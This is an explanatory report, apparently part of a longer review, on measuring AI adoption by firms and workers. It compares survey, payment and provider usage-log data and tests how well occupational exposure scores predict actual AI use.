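In early 2025 about 7% of US firms used AI to produce goods or services. The EU average for the same use was about 4%, and only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the United States. In Europe, AI use for any purpose was about five times as common as use for production, which is where the table's estimate of 20% comes from.

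The St. Louis Fed applied the European ratio to the American figure and estimated that about 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose in early 2025. This estimate is much harder to accept, because the Census Bureau got 17% when it asked about every business function later that year. The broader wording less than doubled the American figure, whereas the difference in Europe was fivefold.

The same economists considered whether the smallest firms explained the gap, since Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees. Leaving these firms out of the BTOS as well made little difference. The European list of technologies is a more likely cause, because someone who forgets about a transcription tool may remember it on seeing "speech recognition". The Census Bureau asked about more technologies or more business functions in two special editions of the BTOS, and both found higher adoption.

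US workers' lead in AI use does not depend on these questions. The economists attribute much of it to differences between the US and Europe in the kinds of workers employed and in how firms manage them. The worker surveys are therefore the better evidence on whether AI is used more at work in the US or Europe, although they cannot show how many firms use it.

Survey results within Europe also depend on the definition used. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports a European Commission survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized companies used AI or "algorithmic management". Algorithmic management covers digital systems that help managers with tasks such as scheduling and staffing, and some of these systems do not involve AI. The 42% therefore does not show that AI adoption has doubled since Eurostat's survey.

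### Samples that lean towards AI users

Two British surveys differ by almost as much as the American ones. The UK government found that 32% of businesses used AI in early 2026, twice the share a year earlier. A survey by Intuit, which sells the accounting software QuickBooks, found that 88% of small British businesses used AI regularly, according to Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026).

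The surveys' dates explain little of this difference. Intuit's figure was already 68% in October 2025, before the government's interviews had started. Its sample may be the larger problem, because businesses that answer a software company's survey are probably more comfortable with technology than those telephoned by a government interviewer. The government set out to interview a representative sample, so its figure is the safer estimate for British businesses as a whole.

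McKinsey's figure of nearly nine in ten also needs careful reading, because 36% of respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, and a single use of AI in one department was enough to count as a yes. We can learn about large organisations from this figure, but little about the average firm.

Payment records avoid some of the problems of surveys because nobody has to remember what the firm uses or decide what counts as AI. Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it pays any amount for an AI product or service during the month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports an adoption rate of 56.8% for October 2026, up from 55.9% in September. In March, Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compared Ramp's own rate of 50.4% with a government estimate of 18.9%.

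Ramp's figure for the share of businesses that pay for AI comes from more than 85,000 businesses, all of which use Ramp. Firms that choose a newer financial technology company may well buy AI sooner than others, and a large sample does not correct for that. It is therefore risky to present the figure as the share of US businesses that pay for AI, as Ramp does, or to refer to "all businesses", as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) does.

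Payment data can also understate AI use. The St. Louis Fed notes that they leave out free tools and AI features built into other software. Ramp thinks its index probably underestimates adoption for such reasons. That may be true of its own customers, but 56.8% isn't necessarily too low for the whole country.

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced changes to the method in June 2026, so part of the rise since March may come from the new calculation. The same announcement described the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%", but four months later more than 40% of Ramp's customers still had no AI payment on record.

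### How much use a yes represents

In most adoption rates, a firm where one person tries a chatbot counts the same as a firm that runs its customer service on AI. But firms' spending on AI varies widely. In October 2026 the median firm in Kharazian's data spent $16.32 on AI per employee, while firms in the top 1% spent a median of $10,200. The top 1% paid 80% of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic received from businesses in the data. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

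Workers who use AI also differ in how much they use it. In November 2025, 41% of US workers used generative AI in their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two-thirds of executives used AI themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Executives' own use may be a poor guide to their staff's, but it shows that people counted as AI users can spend very little time using it.

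Subtracting an adoption rate from an exposure score does not measure the gap between exposure and use, because an exposure score of 94% refers to the tasks in an occupation, while an adoption rate of 25% refers to firms. If every firm used AI for a single task, firm adoption would be 100%, but people would still be doing nearly all the work that AI could do.

Adoption rates also show little about how much decision-making companies hand over to AI. In the European Commission's survey, most companies that used AI or algorithmic management called their use limited and experimental. Most companies said people still made the decisions, and only 2% reported full automation.

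## What do AI providers' usage logs show, and what do they miss?

Surveys can show that a firm uses AI, but seldom which tasks it uses AI for. AI companies have better evidence because they hold records of what their customers ask for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft use AI models to match samples of these usage logs to the work descriptions in O\*NET. Researchers can then compare what AI could do with what people ask it to do.

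### How a conversation becomes a task

O\*NET describes work at several levels of detail, including task statements, about 2,000 broader "detailed work activities" and 332 still broader "intermediate work activities", such as editing written materials or documents. The three companies match their logs to different levels. They also define one chat differently, as Bick, Blandin and colleagues explain in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

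| Company | What counts as one chat | Match in O\*NET |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A whole conversation | One task statement |
| OpenAI | A single message from the user, with the ten before it as context | One intermediate activity |
| Microsoft | A whole conversation | Every intermediate activity it contains, each with an equal share |

If someone sends 20 messages to polish one letter, Anthropic and Microsoft count one chat and OpenAI counts 20.

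Anthropic's classifier turns each conversation and each O\*NET task statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then assigns the conversation to the task with the closest numbers (Yin and Ogut, *Who Uses AI?*, 2026). Every conversation is therefore assigned a task, even if no statement fits it well.

Microsoft's method separates what the user wants from what the AI does. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted 105,000 conversations this way from M365 Copilot Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's office software. For example, if someone asks why a printer won't connect, the user's goal is to repair equipment and Copilot's action is to give technical advice. The average conversation contained 1.68 work activities on the user's side and 3.26 on Copilot's. The activities most typical of Copilot's side were advising, assisting and providing information, which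 suggests that it usually helped with a task rather than taking it over.

AI models also judge whether a conversation is about work. For the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, including whether the use was for work, coursework or personal purposes. This method protects users' privacy but makes errors hard for outsiders to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of the data. In its pilot scheme, three outside research groups designed their own studies, but Anthropic collected the data.

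### Chatbots, agents and automated requests

The share of use that is for work varies by product. Counts and colleagues estimate that 82% to 89% of Copilot Chat use is for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. Their data exclude requests that people make inside a document or email without opening the chat. Anthropic (2026) found in the June edition of its Economic Index that about 35% of conversations in Claude's chat service and Cowork, an agent product, were personal on weekdays, and just under 50% were at weekends.

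Companies can also connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API). A retailer's system could send every customer complaint to Claude for sorting without anyone typing into a chat window. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its API was automated, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai, its chat service.

A conversation can count as automated even if the user has not delegated the task. Anthropic calls a conversation automated if the user gives an instruction and adds little else, as with "translate this document". The category also includes exchanges in which the user asks for an email and then for a more casual version. The user may well check that email and rewrite half of it before sending it, in which case they have not delegated the task.

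The API figure is also over a year old, and the newer evidence is hard to interpret. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported a slight rise in augmentation in both chat and API traffic. PPC Land, a marketing news site, put the augmentation figure for chat at 53%, up from 52%, and described a sharp fall in API automation. It attributed that fall to a change in how workflows are classified, so the fall is poor evidence that businesses are automating less.

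The June edition compares chat and Cowork with Claude Code, an agent used mostly for programming. A model rated how much freedom each user left to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people left Claude more freedom on the same kinds of work, and the rest because they used Claude Code for different work. When the output was a blog post or article, for example, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

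Claude Code usually runs on stronger models, which could explain part of this difference. But among conversations that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's mid-range models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. A study of chat logs alone would therefore understate how much work people hand over to AI.

In usage logs, a move from one product to another could also look like a change in what people use AI for. The Decoder reports that coding made up 35% of Claude.ai use in February 2026 but was increasingly moving to the API, where Claude Code accounts for a growing share. Counts and colleagues saw programming fall as a share of Copilot Chat use and suggested that programmers might be switching to specialised tools.

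Agents also make it harder to measure the quantity of use. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) notes that an agent can work on its own for minutes or hours, whereas chats are often short. A count of sessions gives a two-hour delegated task the same weight as a question about punctuation. OpenAI also reports that the number of weekly business users of Codex, its coding agent, grew 108-fold in legal work and fivefold in engineering, but without the starting numbers, readers can learn little from these multiples about where most agents are used.

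### Building observed exposure

Anthropic's measure, observed exposure, combines usage logs with the 2023 exposure scores. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, built it in four steps:

1. Feasibility: they kept only the tasks that the 2023 scores rated as exposed, with or without added software.
2. Use: they counted the task as covered if enough work-related Claude use matched it in data from August and November 2025.
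3. Type of use: they gave a covered task full weight for fully automated use and half weight for augmentation.
4. Averaging: they multiplied each task's weight by the share of working time it takes, then added up the results for the occupation.

To score a group of occupations, they averaged the occupations by employment.

Suppose an office job consists of four tasks:

| Task | Share of time | Feasible? | Enough use? | Type of use | Weight | Contribution |
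|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer routine questions | 30% | Yes | Yes | Automated | 1 | 30% |
| Write reports | 20% | Yes | Yes | Augmentation | 0.5 | 10% |
| Check invoices | 25% | Yes | No | None | 0 | 0% |
| Greet visitors | 25% | No | No | None | 0 | 0% |

- Feasible share = 30% + 20% + 25% = 75%
- Observed exposure = 30% + 10% = 40%

Only 25 points of the 35-percentage-point gap come from a feasible task without enough recorded use. The other 10 come from giving augmentation half weight.

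The same reasoning applies to the best-known result, that 94% of work in computer and mathematical occupations is feasible and 33% is covered. The covered tasks would take up 33% of working time if all the recorded use were automated, and 66% if it were all augmentation. Between 28% and 61% of working time is therefore spent on feasible tasks that show too little use to count as covered. That gap is large, but the 33% figure does not mean that Claude is absent from two-thirds of the work.

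Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%. Customer service representatives came next, largely because companies increasingly send such work through the API. Data entry keyers had 67%. About 30% of US workers were in occupations with no coverage, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards. Zero coverage means the occupation's listed tasks appeared too rarely to pass the threshold. A bartender might still use Claude to write a menu, but the classifier would probably match that conversation to another occupation's task.

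Several of these choices were judgement calls, including the threshold for "enough" use and the half weight for augmentation. Massenkoff and McCrory report that occupations' rankings hardly changed when they made different choices. That supports using the measure to compare occupations, but the scores themselves still depend on the choices. With full weight for augmentation, the invented office job would score 50% instead of 40%.

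Observed exposure cannot independently test the theoretical exposure score because it is calculated partly from that score. A task that the 2023 raters rated as not exposed adds nothing to observed exposure, however often people use Claude for it. Observed exposure can therefore never exceed theoretical exposure, and some correlation between the two is guaranteed.

The raw logs provide a somewhat better test. Of the observed use, 97% was for tasks rated feasible, and 68% was for tasks rated as needing no added software. Only about 15% of all tasks had that top rating, so use does cluster where the raters expected. But almost anything people do in a chat window is work with text or code, so few conversations could match physical tasks such as pruning trees or moving boxes. The 97% figure also does not show that the raters were right about tasks they rated feasible but for which nobody used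 Claude.

Because the measure covers only Claude, it also misses work that people do with other companies' AI. In its June edition, Anthropic compared the measure with survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users, who on average thought AI could do a larger share of their tasks than observed exposure indicated. This gap does not show how much use the measure misses, because the survey asked what AI could do entirely on its own, not what respondents used it for. Anthropic, however, took the gap to mean that respondents use AI for more than the measure records.

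### Why a share of chats is not an adoption rate

Many studies use logs in a simpler way and report each task's share of all chats. It is tempting to treat a task with a large share as one that most workers do with AI. Bick and colleagues show why this is a mistake. The number of chats about a task depends on three things:

- ω, its prevalence, meaning the task's share of all work
- a, its adoption rate, meaning the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it
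- n, the number of chats it takes to get help with the task once

Multiplying them gives a quantity proportional to the number of chats. A task's share is that product divided by the sum of the products for all tasks:

share of chats = (ω × a × n) / (sum of ω × a × n over all tasks)

Suppose writing emails makes up 10% of work, 20% of the people who write them use AI, and each email takes three chats. Suppose also that reviewing contracts makes up 2% of work, 60% of reviewers use AI, and each contract takes one chat.

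- Emails: 0.10 × 0.20 × 3 = 0.060
- Contracts: 0.02 × 0.60 × 1 = 0.012

Emails generate five times as many chats, although people who review contracts are three times as likely to use AI.

Shares also don't measure overall growth. If adoption doubled for every task, the shares would stay the same. A share can also fall while use rises. Between June and September 2025, requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of Copilot Chat use. Counts and colleagues point out that people may have been asking for just as much information while using Copilot more for other things.

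Comparing a task's share of AI sessions with its estimated share of people's time can remove the effect of how common the task is. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the sessions and an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Its share of sessions was therefore about 1.2 times its share of time, which is somewhat high. That could mean more researchers use Claude for data analysis, or that each analysis takes more sessions. The logs can't distinguish between these explanations without information about people who do not use Claude.

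### Comparing the logs with a survey

Bick and colleagues obtained adoption rates by asking workers directly, in four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey from August 2025 to May 2026. Workers named their occupation and saw its ten most important activities in O\*NET. They marked which of these their job involved and which they regularly did with generative AI.

The researchers used the survey answers to calculate each activity's share of all AI-assisted work, then compared it with the activity's share of chats at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The correlation was below 0.4 for every pair of sources, including pairs of companies. If the companies' logs all measured the same thing, they should correlate much more strongly with each other, even if the survey were badly wrong.

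The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to classification. O\*NET usually describes work by its purpose, whereas a conversation shows what someone is doing at that moment. If an economics professor asks for help with a dataset, the right match is "Research topics in area of expertise", one of the tasks O\*NET lists for that job. A classifier that doesn't know the user's job may well choose a general activity about finding trends in data, which isn't among those tasks.

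Editing written materials accounts for more than 15% of OpenAI's chats, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this activity. Most people who edit at work do it as part of another task, such as preparing a report, a contract or a lesson. Counts and colleagues found the same excess in Copilot's data and offered a similar explanation. So many conversations involve general activities like editing that the ten most common account for 46% to 61% of use in the logs, compared with 22% in the survey.

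These errors can carry over into occupation scores. If a personnel manager uses Claude to revise a staff policy and the classifier labels the task as editing, the conversation may raise the score for editors but not the score for personnel managers. Massenkoff and McCrory reduce this problem by splitting use between tasks with very similar descriptions, but that does not help when the right task has a quite different description.

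The survey also has weaknesses. Workers may misremember what they use AI for, and they could report using it only for the ten activities shown on the screen. A lawyer whose ten did not include editing could not report edits under that heading, which probably makes use look less concentrated than it is. The data also come from different periods. The Anthropic figures in the comparison date from a March 2025 release, before agents became a large part of Claude use. A low correlation therefore cannot show which source is right, but it is a good reason not to treat any company's usage shares as representative of AI use across the economy.

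OpenAI has tried to solve the problem of unknown occupations. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, linked more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages to the jobs that users had stated. The users worked in eight fields, such as engineering, law and marketing. The researchers found that:

- 61.5% of messages concerned generic work, such as writing emails
- 21.8% concerned work typical of the user's own occupation
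- 16.8% concerned work typical of another occupation

Chin and Richmond suggest that AI may be widening people's jobs, as when a salesperson analyses customer data that would once have gone to an analyst. Some of this widening is probably real, but O\*NET's task lists are incomplete. Among designers, 75% of job-specific messages fell outside their own field, yet designers may have been making marketing materials long before ChatGPT. The study has no record of what the same people did without AI, so its data cannot separate new tasks from old ones that O\*NET had left out. Barely a fifth of the messages clearly belonged to the sender's own occupation, so it is risky to infer people's occupations from what they ask AI to do.

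### Whose work the logs contain

Usage logs describe only the people who use a particular product, even if every conversation is classified correctly. According to Yin and Ogut, computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise ones. Food preparation workers account for 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations. Collecting more data from the same users would make these figures more precise without making them more representative.

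Economists use exposure measures to look for AI's effects on jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory, for example, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers. Yin and Ogut tested whether the choice of logs affects such results. They rebuilt Anthropic's measure in ten versions, using different releases of Claude consumer and enterprise data and data from Microsoft Copilot. They kept the task ratings, the statistical method and the 2015 to 2024 employment data the same.

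Changing only the platform data altered the estimated effect of exposure on employment by a factor of 1.9. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest consumer data from Claude, and 0.22 points using the latest. Anthropic's consumer and enterprise data gave effects with opposite signs in every release that included both, so whether exposure appeared to reduce or increase employment depended on which dataset a researcher used.

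Yin and Ogut attribute the reversal to differences between who uses chat and who uses the API. This explanation may be too narrow, because the same company can use chat for some work and automate other work through the API. The occupations in these data also come from the content of conversations, not from what users say about themselves. In Anthropic's June survey, managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. When a manager asks Claude for code, the logs record a programmer's task. Some of the apparent shortage of managers on the platform is therefore due to managers using it for other kinds of work.

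As a partial correction, Yin and Ogut weighted each occupation by its share of US employment. The estimated effect shrank by 93% with Anthropic's data and was no longer distinguishable from zero. With Microsoft's data, whose mix of occupations is closer to that of the workforce, it shrank by 42% and remained statistically significant. Reweighting also removed 45% of the association between higher coverage and slower job growth in official forecasts, which had supported Anthropic's measure.

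Reweighting cannot correct for differences within an occupation. For example, accountants who use Claude may bring it different tasks than other accountants would. Logs also miss workers who do not use AI, including anyone who has lost a job to it. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage data are better evidence of AI helping its current users than of AI replacing workers.

### Agent files as a trace of delegation

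The agent files that Lee and colleagues studied are more direct evidence of delegation than chats are. They come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each file describes a job for an agent and gives instructions for doing it. The researchers started with about 3.8 million files, collected in July 2026. They removed those that were incomplete, duplicated, not in English or unrelated to work, which left about 888,000.

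They then measured how closely the descriptions resembled 17,951 O\*NET tasks. They scored each of 748 occupations by averaging the results for its tasks, weighted by importance. An occupation scores highly if people have published many agents for similar work, regardless of those people's own occupations.

The scores followed estimates of what AI can technically do more closely than they followed Claude use. Lee and colleagues suggest that people take the trouble to build an agent only where AI can do the work reliably, whereas they can try a chatbot on any task. If so, agent files are better evidence than chat logs of where delegation is practical.

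Technical ability does not fully explain the pattern. Better-paid occupations had higher scores among those requiring a bachelor's degree or less, but lower scores among those requiring a master's degree or more. The researchers think that advanced professional work may be hard to specify beforehand, or that professionals may have more say over how quickly they turn it into a fixed procedure. Another possibility is that hospitals and law firms build agents but do not publish the files. The same patterns appeared in a separate collection from the Manus Skills Marketplace, but its contributors also chose to share their work, so this does little to rule out that last explanation.

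The index is useful for comparing occupations, but it cannot show what percentage of their work people have delegated.

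## How well do exposure scores predict who uses AI?

Surveys can show whether people with high exposure scores are more likely to use AI, but usage logs can't, because they only record people who use it. Bick and colleagues ran the most detailed test so far, using the same four survey rounds that they compared with chat logs. Nearly 14,000 workers marked which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did (4.7 on average) and which of those they regularly did with generative AI.

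The answers give an adoption rate for each occupation (the share of its workers who use AI at work) and for each task (the share of people doing the task who use AI for it). Occupations and tasks ranked similarly from one round to the next, with correlations of about 0.8 and 0.75, so the rates are not mostly noise. The rates are probably too low, because workers may not notice AI that is built into other software.

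### Differences between occupations and between tasks

The researchers compared these rates with six exposure scores. They measured the fit with R-squared, the share of the variation in adoption that a score accounts for, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Only the three scores from Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 rubric rate individual tasks.

| Score | What it measures | R-squared, occupations | R-squared, tasks |
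|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suitability for machine learning | 0.006 | n/a |
| α | Tasks an LLM alone could speed up | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| Webb | Overlap with AI patents | 0.228 | n/a |
| β | As α, with half weight for added software | 0.402 | 0.338 |
| ζ | As α, with full weight for added software | 0.496 | 0.439 |
| Felten and colleagues | Human abilities that AI can match | 0.529 | n/a |

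The score that best predicted AI use dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its designers could not have fitted it to how people later used chatbots, so explaining half of the differences in use between occupations is a real success.

The poor result for α is more surprising. By 2025, chatbots could do some things that had counted as needing added software in 2023, such as browsing the web. That may be why ζ, which gives such software full weight, fits better. British workers' reports from 2023 and 2024 had implied a weight of only about a third for this software. Both results could be right if more of the software had reached workers by the time of the American study, but this is a guess, because that study did not estimate the weight.

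### Why the same score fails for individuals

ζ and the Felten score each explain about half of the variation between occupations. When Bick and colleagues used them to predict whether a particular worker used AI, R-squared fell to 0.081 and 0.086.

A small example shows why. Suppose two occupations have 100 workers each, and that 70 use AI in the first and 30 in the second. A score that puts the first occupation higher accounts for the whole difference between them. But it cannot pick out the 30 people in the first occupation who don't use AI, or the 30 in the second who do. Statisticians measure this with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

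- Between the occupations: each rate is 0.2 away from the overall rate of 0.5, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04.
- Among all 200 workers: the variance of a yes-or-no answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- Share of individual variation explained: 0.04/0.25 = 16%.

Even a perfect occupational score would therefore explain only 16% of the variation among these workers. In an economy with many occupations and the same overall variances, a score that explained half of the variation between occupations would explain 8% of the variation among workers.

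The real figures are very close to these. Workers' exact occupations explained 17.6% of the variation in individual use, and the two exposure scores explained slightly less than half of that. Most of the scores' failure to predict individual use therefore comes from differences among people in the same occupation, which no occupational score could capture.

The August 2026 version of the paper by Bick and colleagues shows that exposure measures explain about half of the variation in AI use across occupations. The July abstract had instead described this as variation "across workers".

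Predicting whether a given worker uses AI for a given task is harder still. ζ explained 2.8% of the variation in this use. Even the exact task explained only 10.7%, slightly less than the worker's occupation (11.1%).

### Jobs with much less or much more AI use than predicted

Bick and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ζ scores and adoption rates, then looked for the occupations furthest from it. The predictions below are adoption rates read off that line, not exposure scores.

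| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 21% | 49% |
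| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Most of the largest shortfalls against predicted use are in clerical work. The researchers suggest that clerical workers may have weaker technical skills or less incentive to try AI, and that fixed procedures, compliance rules and confidential records may limit their use of it. The results for tasks fit this explanation. Only 5% of people who prescribe medical treatments use AI to do so, against a prediction of 26%. Among people who check documents for accuracy or compliance, 8% use AI for the task, against a prediction of 28%.

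At the other end, the researchers point to autonomy. Chief executives and many repairers can decide how to do their work, so they can try AI without asking anyone. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing which occupations stood out, and they did not measure autonomy or compliance rules.

Low use among clerks could also mean that AI is doing some of their work without them. If a company's software uses AI to answer a customer automatically, a survey of customer service representatives will not record that use. Customer service and data entry both ranked high in Anthropic's observed exposure, which counts such automated requests.

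By contrast, *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026) found that clerical jobs had much less Claude use than exposure scores predicted. Its data, from March 2025, left out employer accounts. The two measures differ in other ways too, but the contrast is consistent with employers automating clerical tasks that few clerks bring to a chatbot. The worker survey is therefore good evidence of who uses AI but weaker evidence of how much work people have handed over to it.

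Some occupations fall above the line because its predictions appear to stop at 61%. No prediction in the published lists is higher, and four occupations share that exact figure, which is probably what the line predicts when all of an occupation's tasks count as exposed. If so, any occupation in which more than 61% of workers use AI will fall above the line, however high its exposure score.

The same problem affects tasks, for which predicted AI use goes no higher than 28%. Legal research and ordering medical tests both have that prediction, so they probably both have the top score, but 50% of people use AI for the first and 14% for the second. Bick and colleagues' summary of their study gives legal research as an example of a use not anticipated in the scores. It seems more likely that the 2023 raters did anticipate it and that the prediction could not go above 28%.

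The surprising figures for manual jobs need even more caution. The lists include any occupation with at least 20 respondents. If only 20 construction equipment operators answered, the margin of error around 61% would be about 21 percentage points either way. Picking out the largest gaps among many occupations also tends to select gaps that chance has exaggerated. And operators who fill in online surveys for money may be more comfortable with technology than their colleagues. The shortfall in clerical work is more convincing, because several similar occupations have it.

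### Differences among people who do the same work

Bick and colleagues call AI adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but only about 16% of occupations have adoption rates above 70%. Rates for individual tasks are lower. More than 40% of tasks have rates above 20%, but fewer than 3% have rates above 50%. The highest rate is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

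An occupation can have a higher adoption rate than any of its tasks because its workers use AI for different things. One programmer may use it to write code, and another to read technical documents. Both count as users in the occupation's rate, but each counts as a user in only one task's rate.

To find out how much AI use depends on the person, the researchers looked at workers who did at least two tasks. The task alone explained 11% of the variation in whether someone used AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raised this to 13%. When the researchers accounted for each person's general tendency to use AI, the figure rose to 44%.

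Part of that jump comes from the survey's design. The survey asked people which tasks they used AI for only if they said they used it at work. Everyone else counts as a non-user for every task, which alone makes people look consistent across tasks. A person's general tendency also includes anything that affects all of their work, such as an employer that bans chatbots or pays for them, so the 44% is not a measure of personality or skill. Bick and colleagues also found signs that using AI on one task encourages people to use it on others.

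Demographic differences can be large even if they explain little of the overall variation. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Allowing for education, occupation and other differences, workers in their twenties were 32 percentage points more likely to have adopted generative AI than those in their fifties. More motivated workers were also more likely to use it. As in the United States, adoption was higher in occupations with higher scores on a Felten-style index.

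Variation within tasks is evidence about why exposure and use differ. If 40% of the people who do a task use AI for it, AI can evidently help with at least some versions of that task, so an inflated exposure score is a poor explanation for why the other 60% don't use it. Some of them may do a harder version of the work under the same O\*NET label, but others probably face an obstacle or have not tried AI.

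### Evidence from Europe

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses face-to-face interviews, most of them held in the first half of 2024, with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Interviewers asked whether people used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT as an example. 12% said yes. The share rose from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of jobs to nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth, so about three-quarters of workers in even the most exposed jobs did not use AI.

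Part of this pattern comes from education and desk work in general. AI use was 10.1 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of exposure. That difference shrank to 6.6 points when Henseke allowed for skills and computer use, and to 4.9 after further adjustments for industry and workplace, which is still large compared with average use of 12%.

These data also partly test the autonomy explanation. AI use rose more with exposure among employees who had a say in their organisation's decisions. Control over the order, method and speed of their own tasks seemed to matter too, but its effect largely disappeared once Henseke accounted for education, type of work and influence over decisions. Influence over decisions may therefore matter more than control over one's own tasks. Men in the most exposed occupations were also 7.5 percentage points more likely to use AI than women in the same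 occupations, another difference that an occupational score cannot capture.

The link between exposure and use varied widely by country. In Romania and Portugal, even workers in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI. The link was stronger in countries where more people spent most of their working time on a computer.

In a British study, Henseke and colleagues scored each job by asking the worker how important each task was, so two people in the same occupation could have different scores. Among 5,762 workers compared within broad occupational groups, reported AI use was 22.6 percentage points higher in jobs three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking than in jobs a quarter of the way up. The gap fell to 14.9 points after the researchers allowed for other workplace technology, which suggests that about a third of the link reflects digital work in general. Exposure did not predict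 the use of automated machinery, which a measure of exposure to language models should not predict.

The British researchers warn that even this agreement could be partly circular. Workers deciding whether their software counts as AI may rely on the same public discussion of exposed jobs that the AI raters learned from. If so, the score would match workers' answers better than it matches their behaviour.

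### Which scores predict adoption by firms

In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) tested five exposure scores on 2,799 Danish firms. They calculated each firm's exposure from the occupations it employed in 2015, then checked whether the firm used AI in 2023 or 2024. An index by Engberg and colleagues, which tracks AI's results on benchmark tests over time, predicted adoption best. Firms that scored one standard deviation higher on this index were 8.9 percentage points more likely to use AI. The 2021 Felten score came next at 6.9 points, though with weaker statistical support. The patent score and the 2023 LLM score had no statistically clear link with adoption.

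The researchers left generative AI out of this test, so the result does not show that the LLM score is a poor guide to chatbot use. They counted a firm as an adopter if it used machine learning, language processing, machine vision or voice recognition. There was little reason to expect a score designed for LLMs to predict which factories would install cameras to inspect their products. An older benchmark-based score, from 2018, also failed. The choice of score made little difference to the overall fit, since each score explained about 21% of the variation in adoption when combined with firm size, industry and other characteristics.

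### Changes in exposure as a predictor

AI has changed a lot since most of these scores were published. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) had three AI models rate O\*NET tasks for four stages of the technology: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) and agents. Their score combines the time AI could save, the share of the task it could finish alone and the share in which people no longer have an advantage. They compared the scores for 141 occupations with the adoption rates from Bick and colleagues' survey.

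| Measure | Correlation with AI use |
|---|---|
| Exposure before generative AI | −0.01 |
| Exposure to chatbots | 0.40 |
| Exposure to reasoning models | 0.57 |
| Exposure to agents | 0.57 |
| Change from before generative AI to agents | 0.71 |
| Change from before generative AI to reasoning models | 0.74 |
| Change from chatbots to reasoning models | 0.77 |

Changes in exposure scores predicted AI use better than the scores themselves did. Suppose two occupations both score 45 for agents, but one scored 25 before generative AI and the other scored 8. Their scores have risen by 20 and 37 points respectively. Earlier AI needed specialists and spread narrowly, so the starting score is almost no help in predicting who uses generative AI today. Subtracting it leaves the part of the score that newer AI added.

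The Danish result is consistent with this, because the index that performed best there measured the change in exposure between 2015 and 2022. However, changes in the new score predict AI use better than its levels do, but not better than every older measure. In the same 141 occupations, ζ had a correlation of 0.73 with AI use, about as high as the changes did, so three years of better models have not produced a much better predictor. The test also used the same American survey, so it does not independently confirm the earlier findings. In addition, the raters were recent models that may have learned which jobs use AI. Henseke and colleagues compared successive models and found that in one of six cases the newer model's ratings had moved towards tasks that people were already using Claude for.

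### Are the scores validated or weak?

Researchers describe the link between exposure and individual use very differently. Henseke calls exposure "a strong and robust predictor" of whether a worker uses AI, while Bick and colleagues call the scores "only mildly predictive" for individuals. The link they found is about equally strong. In the European data, one standard deviation of exposure goes with 10.1 percentage points more use, and 12% of workers use AI. A rough calculation gives the share of individual variation that exposure explains:

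0.101² / (0.12 × 0.88) ≈ 0.10, or 10%

The American figure is 8% to 9%. The European estimate allows for age, sex and country, so the two are not exactly comparable. But a score can be strongly associated with average use and still leave about 90% of the differences between individuals unexplained.

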